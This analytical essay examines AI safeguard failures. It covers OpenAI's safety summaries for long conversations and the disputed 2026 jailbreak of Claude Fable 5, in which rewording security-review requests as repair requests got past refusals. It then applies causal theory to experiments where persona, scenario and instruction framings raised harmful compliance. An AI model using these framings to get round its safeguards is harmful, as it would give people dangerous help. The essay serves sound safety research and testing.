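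The statement deserves some weight, because OpenAI can see far more conversations than any outside researcher and has little to gain from telling customers that its product becomes less safe in long conversations. But OpenAI gave no failure rates, did not define "long" and did not name the models. It had made GPT-5 the default model only that month, so much of its experience probably came from earlier models. Controlled tests have since found that the effects of length differ between models and kinds of text, so a general warning about length does not identify which conversations are at risk.

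OpenAI also said that its filters sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was. A long conversation might explain why the model wrote a harmful answer, but not why the classifier let it through.

### Carrying warnings forward

In May 2026, OpenAI announced changes meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge gradually. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. The company revised its policies with mental health experts and trained the model to consider those signs when it answers.

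Those signs may also appear in an earlier conversation. For these cases, OpenAI developed safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier messages relevant to a serious risk. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then refuse to give details, try to calm the situation or direct the user to help, even if nothing in the current conversation would have raised concern.

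OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations it had designed to resemble high-risk situations, measured how often the model gave the intended safe response, and reported improvements.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

In its announcement, OpenAI does not give the rates before or after the changes, or say whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. "Improved by 50%" usually means a relative change. If the model had given a safe response 40% of the time, a relative improvement of 50% would raise this to 60%, while an improvement of 50 percentage points would raise it to 90%.

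The earlier system must have failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long self-harm conversations, whether the 50% gain was relative or in percentage points. A rate can't exceed 100%, so a relative gain of 50% requires a starting rate of two-thirds or less, and a gain of 50 points requires one of 50% or less. These were deliberately hard cases, so they don't show how often the system failed in ordinary use.

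This seems to conflict with an earlier OpenAI claim, reported by The Decoder, that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. A model that scores 95% on a test cannot improve by 50% on it, so the two tests must differ in their conversations, scoring or model. A claim that a model is reliable in long conversations therefore means little without a description of the test.

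A larger percentage gain also does not necessarily mean a larger reduction in danger. If the percentages are relative to the starting rate, a 16% gain could raise the safe-response rate from 80% to about 93%, which removes almost two thirds of the failures. A 50% gain could raise it from 20% to 30%, which removes only an eighth of them. Without the starting rates, readers cannot tell whether the changes reduced failures more for self-harm or for harm to others.

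OpenAI also had the summaries rated in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without summaries. OpenAI did not publish how often the model was unnecessarily cautious in sensitive but harmless conversations, where a mistaken summary would matter most. All these results come from the company's own tests.

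### Why a successful remedy doesn't identify the cause

The summaries could have helped for several reasons, so these gains don't show that ChatGPT had been failing because it lost track of earlier messages. When the warning sign was in a separate conversation, the model may never have received it, and the problem would then be missing information rather than a safeguard that weakened with length. Within one conversation, the model might have connected the messages correctly but given the risk too little weight, as some models did in the tests with inferred aims. Any note about danger might also make the model more cautious, regardless of its content.

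The announcement doesn't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the new training either. OpenAI presents the summaries as a way to carry information between conversations, so the improvement in long single conversations may have come entirely from the training.

A more direct test would give the same model the same final request with an accurate summary, an equally long neutral note, a warning unrelated to the user, or a copy of the relevant earlier messages. If only the accurate summary and the copied messages helped, the model probably needed the information. If the unrelated warning helped as much, general caution would be the better explanation. Running all four versions after short and long conversations would show whether length also matters. Even then, the results might not apply to the conversations that prompted OpenAI's earlier statement.

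### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 began with a reported jailbreak. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic released only to selected security partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called government officials with its report two days after the release. At least five other companies called, though Axios does not say whether any of them had repeated Amazon's test. The export order came the next evening. Both Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) and Anthropic trace the order to Amazon's finding.

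The government and Anthropic disagreed about what Amazon had found. Sources told Axios that the report showed access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. The White House adviser David Sacks said publicly that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the chief executive had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known. The company added that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass, and that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

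The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which she says that Anthropic is not paying her. By her account, the researchers gave three models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when asked for a security review but complied when asked for repairs. The researchers then turned the repairs into scripts for testing them, which took several steps by hand.

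This is a better comparison than most public reports offer, because the researchers changed the request but used the same kind of material. However, the two requests were also for different tasks. Fable might have responded to the wording, the apparent purpose or the form of the answer. Moussouris does not give the number of attempts, so her account doesn't show how often either request would get the same response again. The researchers, not the model, also produced some of the final result.

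Moussouris argues that the finding was not a bypass, because repairing code is what defenders need from a model. Anthropic's July description of Fable's classifiers partly supports this. It lists repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. However, it lists developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, as high-risk work that the classifiers should block. Anthropic says that in one case in Amazon's report, Fable produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic calls the episode routine defensive work, but that output seems to belong to a category Anthropic meant to block.

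Anthropic's stronger argument is that the output gave attackers nothing new. Every other model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On the company's proposed severity scale, a jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets the lowest rating, whatever its other features. Anthropic gives the example of a famous software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw would have been serious before anyone else could find it, but would rate zero today. Researchers who replicate a jailbreak years later could therefore get exactly the same output and still rate its severity differently.

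### Whether anyone reproduced the finding

None of these accounts gives a success rate from an independent rerun of Amazon's prompts. Moussouris reviewed the report but does not mention repeating the experiment. Anthropic reproduced the output with other models, which shows that the flaws were easy to find but not how reliably Amazon's method got past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic states that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but gives no figures from those tests. FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks doesn't settle the question either, because a method as narrow as Amazon's would not have counted.

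Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic did not publish how often the original safeguards blocked it, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The new classifier's success also doesn't show why the original safeguards failed, because a classifier can block an answer regardless of why the model wrote it.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. This supports Moussouris's prediction that any attempt to block the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. She also claimed that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, but the 99% figure counts against that, at least for the technique in the report.

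The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary cites Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The decision does not show whether Amazon's finding was correct, or whether it was as serious as officials first believed.

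### A separate claim based on screenshots

Shortly after Fable's release, a hacker known online as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have jailbroken it and posted several screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's response that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it can check its own records, and readers can't tell from a screenshot which model wrote the text.

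Such a mistake is easy to make because the service can switch from Fable to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, when a conversation enters a sensitive area. SecurityWeek does not say whether that happened here. Anthropic also distinguished between getting the model to continue after it had refused, which it called a familiar weakness of language models, and getting past the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. The hacker might have done only the first.

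These qualifications can disappear as a claim spreads. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) states as fact that someone bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. A comment below the post credits Pliny, although Amazon's report led to the suspension. Readers who combine the two stories could take the government's action as confirmation of the screenshots, which came from someone else using a different method.

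## Why naming a single cause misleads

Public accounts of a safeguard failure usually name one cause, such as a clever role, a long conversation or a careless company. Philosophers and epidemiologists have long studied the same habit in explanations of fires and diseases. Two of their theories help show what "the role caused it" can mean when several conditions act together.

### Mackie's short circuit

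Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, describes a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire, and it was not sufficient, because it would not have started one without flammable material nearby. The investigators mean that the short circuit and certain other conditions were together enough to start a fire, and that those other conditions were not enough without it. Mackie calls this an inus condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

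Suppose the bookshop's assistant names the murderer whenever a message contains at least two of three things: an assigned role, a story, and instructions about the answer. The full rule is

(role and story) or (role and instructions) or (story and instructions)

Each of the three is an inus condition. Suppose a customer sends a message with a role and a story, and the assistant gives away the ending. On Mackie's analysis, "the role caused the spoiler" often implies that the role is at least an inus condition, that it was present, that the rest of its set (here the story) was present, and that no sufficient set lacking the role was present. All four claims are true, but they are equally true of the story, so the role was a cause of the spoiler but not the only one.

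Now the customer also adds instructions. Whichever part the shop removes, the other two are still enough, so the last of the four claims is false for every part. On this analysis, no single part caused the spoiler. Mackie accepts the same result when two bullets pierce a man's heart at the same moment, because people also hesitate to say that either bullet killed him. A tester who deletes one part at a time will always get a spoiler and may conclude that no part of the message matters.

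### Rothman's component causes

In *Causes*, Rothman (1976) set out to connect philosophers' ideas about causes with the quantities that epidemiologists measure. In the resulting model, which Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. A disease can have several sufficient causes, and a component can belong to more than one.

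In the bookshop, each pair of parts belongs to a different sufficient cause. Each sufficient cause also includes components that nobody mentions, such as the model version and the lack of a filter that looks for endings. Rothman's original definition of a cause, which *Educational note* quotes, covers anything that "initiates or permits" the effect, so a missing filter is as much a cause as the role. If the software samples tokens at random, even these conditions don't guarantee a spoiler, so the random draw has to count as another component.

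In this model, the measured effect of a condition can change while the mechanism stays the same. Suppose customers never write instructions about the answer. If 5% of messages contain a story, adding a role to every message raises the spoiler rate from zero to 5%. If 80% contain a story, adding the role raises it from zero to 80%. Two testers could therefore report very different effects for the same role if stories are more common in one tester's messages than in the other's.

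Shares of responsibility also overlap. In an invented example from Rothman and Greenland, a cancer affects 1 in 100,000 people a year among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. Of those 12 cases, smoking accounts for 9 (75%) and drinking for 8 (67%). The shares add up to 142% because some cases need both. *The causal pie model* paraphrases Rothman's example of a lamp that needs five things to shine. Each is 100% responsible for the light, so the shares total 500%.

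### What average rates reveal about single requests

Different sets of sufficient causes can often explain the same data, so *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* considers Rothman's model more useful for thinking about causes than for inferring them. But *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) shows that data can sometimes prove that two conditions belong to the same sufficient cause, whichever set is correct.

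Simple counting can show that some failures require two conditions together. In the experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues that included or omitted each part of a fictional frame, 19.3% of requests got harmful help with the scenario alone and 26.4% with the instructions alone. Together these make up at most 45.7% of requests, even if the two groups don't overlap. With both parts, 65.8% got harmful help, so at least 20.1% of requests got it with both parts but with neither part alone. The same calculation gives a minimum of 13.5% for the persona and scenario, and 6.8% for the persona and instructions.

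These minimums are stronger evidence than an interaction in the average odds because they still hold after averaging over models and frames. They depend on the judge's labels, but random sampling can't explain them. The same count can't prove anything about all three parts together. The rates for the three pairs add up to 167%, so every request that got harmful help with the complete frame might also have got it with one of the pairs.

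### Dividing the credit

The complete frame raised harmful compliance by 66.3 percentage points. The separate effects of its three parts sum to 21.6 points when each part is added alone to a bare request, and to 73.4 points when each is removed from the complete frame. If the parts are added one after another, their effects always sum to 66.3 points, but each part's share depends on the order.

| Order in which the parts are added | Persona | Scenario | Instructions |
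|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, scenario, instructions | 3.7 | 32.9 | 29.7 |
| Persona, instructions, scenario | 3.7 | 29.3 | 33.3 |
| Scenario, persona, instructions | 31.2 | 5.4 | 29.7 |
| Scenario, instructions, persona | 14.4 | 5.4 | 46.5 |
| Instructions, persona, scenario | 24.5 | 29.3 | 12.5 |
| Instructions, scenario, persona | 14.4 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| Average | 15.3 | 23.6 | 27.4 |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends them for explaining why two forecasts differ, because they add up to the whole difference and do not depend on the order in which the inputs are changed.

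Which condition counts as the "main cause" still depends on the outcome the researcher measures. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a Shapley value is underdetermined unless the researcher specifies the rule for assigning a value to each combination. The instructions get the most credit for harmful compliance, but the same calculation on the 73.6-point fall in refusals gives the most to the scenario, with 31.7 points, compared with 23.1 for the instructions and 18.8 for the persona.

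Shapley values also hide the interaction. Harmful compliance was 18% with the persona alone, 19% with the scenario alone and 26% with the instructions alone, but treating the values as fixed effects would predict 29%, 38% and 41%. The values predict the rates better when one part is removed from the complete frame, with errors of 1 to 6 points.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a simpler example of the problem. Suppose an output equals X₁ + 2X₂X₃ and each input goes from 0 to 1. The output rises to 3, and each input gets a credit of 1. But setting X₁ back to 0 lowers the output by 1, while setting X₂ or X₃ back lowers it by 2. The paper solves this by giving interacting inputs their credit as a group. In the frame experiment every pair interacts, so this would leave all 66.3 points undivided in a single group.

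### Mistakes in diagnosis and repair

The persona raises harmful compliance by 3.7 points when added to bare requests and by 31.2 points when added to a scenario. A tester who tries it only on bare requests may conclude that personas are harmless. That mistake would matter most in a product for writing fiction, where nearly every message already contains a scenario.

People also tend to blame whatever changed last or is easiest to see. Rothman and Greenland compare this to treating a light switch as the only cause of the light, a mistake that becomes obvious when the bulb burns out. A jailbreak prompt is like the switch, because the user can see it and change it. The model version, the sampling settings and the missing filter are more like the wiring, which is also necessary but harder to see.

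The apparent cause also depends on which conditions vary. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of chicken whose legs turn yellow if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees yellow legs in only one and calls the trait genetic. A farmer who keeps only that breed but uses two kinds of corn blames the diet. Similarly, someone who sends one jailbreak to ten models will blame the weak model, while someone who sends ten prompts to that model will blame the prompt.

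Mackie explains such disagreements with the idea of a causal field, the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. Someone who asks why an assistant spoiled a novel today, when it refused yesterday, is comparing that assistant's conversations, and the message it received can be the answer. Someone who asks why it spoiled the novel when other shops' assistants refused the same message is comparing different assistants, and the message can't be the answer because they all received it.

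A repair, like a diagnosis, can fail because it accounts for only one of several sufficient causes. If the bookshop blocks only the combination of role and story, a customer can still combine instructions with either the role or the story. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* calculates how often people complete two sufficient causes of a disease at once. If each cause depends on a separate component that 40% of people have, and the components are independent, 16% of exposed people complete both. Blocking only one of the causes would not protect them. Redundancy is probably more common in jailbreaks, because attackers combine techniques on purpose.

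A developer who wants to know whether a failure is fixed therefore has to test the reported prompt and also versions of it with parts removed or replaced. In the frame experiment, a version without the persona still got harmful help on 65.8% of requests, and a filter that recognised only the complete frame would have missed it.

### Testing combinations

A full factorial experiment avoids these mistakes, but the number of responses it needs doubles with each condition that can be present or absent. Chowdhury and colleagues tested 457 requests, each in eight versions made by including or omitting three parts, in four frames on four models, which took 58,496 responses. With ten parts, the same design would take about 7.5 million responses before any repeated sampling, and computing exact Shapley values would require all of them.

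A fractional factorial design saves effort by testing a selected share of the combinations. The eight rates show what this can cost. Suppose the researchers had tested only the three versions with a single part and the complete frame. The persona's average effect would be the mean rate with it minus the mean rate without it:

(17.7 + 80.2)/2 − (19.3 + 26.4)/2 ≈ 26 points

The other four versions give an estimate of about 11 points, and all eight together give about 18. The two sets of four disagree because neither can separate the persona's effect from the interaction between the scenario and the instructions. Larger designs can separate single effects from pairs, but only if interactions among three or more conditions are negligible. In the frame experiment, those interactions are far from negligible when effects are measured in percentage points, as the impossible prediction of 118% for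 the complete frame showed.

Combinatorial testing has the more modest aim of including every pair of settings in at least one test. For ten conditions, six tests are enough. One test omits all ten conditions, and each condition appears in a different set of three of the other five tests. There are exactly ten such sets. Any two of them overlap, so every pair of conditions occurs together in some test. Because the sets all differ, each condition in a pair also occurs without the other.

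| Design | Versions needed for ten conditions | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of every pair | 6 | That some combination fails, but not which conditions matter |
| Complete prompt, and one part removed at a time | 11 | The effect of each part when all the others are present |
| A suitable fractional factorial | 128 | Average effects of single conditions and pairs, if larger interactions are negligible |
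| Full factorial | 1,024 | Every interaction |

Pair coverage, which tests every pair of settings at least once, suits software that fails every time two particular settings are combined. It works less well for language models, because a combination that makes a model give harmful help on only 20% of attempts must be tried 14 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Another condition in the same test can also suppress the failure, much as a sentence about a political campaign made two models refuse more often in Kanke's study.

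A practical plan is to use pair coverage to find combinations that fail, then run a full factorial on the three or four conditions that seem to matter. The second stage needs new requests because the combinations that looked worst in the first stage did so partly by chance. Spreading too little data over many combinations also makes the estimates imprecise. VanderWeele and Richardson discuss a bladder cancer study that divided 406 people into eight groups by smoking and two gene variants, the smallest of which had 16 people. The odds ratio for people with all three risk factors, compared with people who had none, was 6.3, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 20.3.

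### When one cause is enough

Smallpox had a single necessary cause, a virus, and disappeared after large-scale vaccination. *Causal models in epidemiology* calls such cases an exception, but they show that a simple account can be right. Mackie similarly points out that the yellow fever virus is part of every set of conditions sufficient to cause the disease, though it is not sufficient alone because some people are immune.

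A safeguard failure can also have a necessary cause. If an output filter reliably catches harmful answers, they can reach the user only when the filter is absent. A company can then prevent failures by using the filter, without working out how each frame affects the model. Rothman and Greenland note that blocking one component prevents every case that depends on it, even if the other components remain unknown. Small models seem to have a partial bottleneck for refusal, which might offer a similar target inside the model.

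One condition can also matter far more than the others. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, making the model infer the harmful aim raised harmful compliance by 45 points, and adding long padding raised it by only 13 more. Listing both as joint causes would be accurate but would obscure how much their effects differ. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* reports a related criticism that defining causes as sets of components adds unnecessary complexity when an effect simply grows with the dose.

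Simple accounts can also predict better when data are scarce, even if they are slightly wrong. Suppose a researcher tests two conditions in all four combinations, with 50 attempts per combination and true failure rates near 50%. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 7 points. An account that adds the two effects together smooths out some of this noise, but it is wrong by a quarter of the interaction in every combination. On average, its predictions are closer to the true rates than the four separate measurements are, unless the interaction exceeds about 14 points. At that sample size, the simple account would do better for the 8-point interaction Fu and colleagues found between length and inference, but much worse for the 34-point interaction between the scenario and instructions.

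### What a conjunctive claim has to predict

The most serious objection to a conjunctive account is that no evidence can refute it. If a replication fails, a defender can always answer that some condition was missing. Mackie's analysis explains why this answer is so easy to give. On his account, someone who makes a causal statement claims that some set of further conditions exists, and they can have good reason to believe this without being able to list the conditions, just as they can know somebody is at the door without knowing who. Mackie regards such "gappy" statements as ordinary and useful. But no number of failed replications can refute a claim that a jailbreak works when certain unnamed conditions hold.

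Rothman and Greenland observe that vague hypotheses are hard to test because their consequences are vague too. They describe a dispute over women who took estrogen and had higher rates of cancer of the womb lining. Critics suggested that estrogen led to the discovery of existing cancers rather than causing them, because it caused bleeding that sent women to a doctor. If so, the risk would be greatest among women who had only recently started taking it, since such bleeding tends to begin early. The association was the same for short-term and long-term users, which ruled out the critics' explanation for all but a small fraction of cases. The data could distinguish the two explanations because each implied a different pattern.

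Before anyone tests a claim about a safeguard failure, the claimant has to list the conditions, including the model version, settings, number of attempts and judge, and say which other differences should not matter. The claimant also has to give expected failure rates, on a stated scale, for the complete combination and for versions with conditions missing. Without the rates for the incomplete versions, a successful replication would confirm that the prompt gets past the safeguard but not that it needs the whole combination to do so.

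In the bookshop, someone might claim that a role and a story together produce spoilers for at least 40% of novels in a single attempt, and that either alone does so for at most 5%. The tester tries the role alone, the story alone, and the combination on 100 novels each. The claim fails if the combination produces spoilers for fewer than 30 novels, or if the role alone or the story alone does so for more than ten. If the claim is true, it has less than a 2% chance of failing each of the three checks. If it passes all three, the combination has produced spoilers for at least 30 novels, while the counts for the role alone and the story alone add up to at most 20.

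If the claim fails, its author may still suspect that an unrecorded condition, such as the system prompt, was different. This suspicion is sometimes correct, but it is a new claim. The author must name the condition, predict the rates with and without it, and test those predictions on novels that nobody has tried yet.
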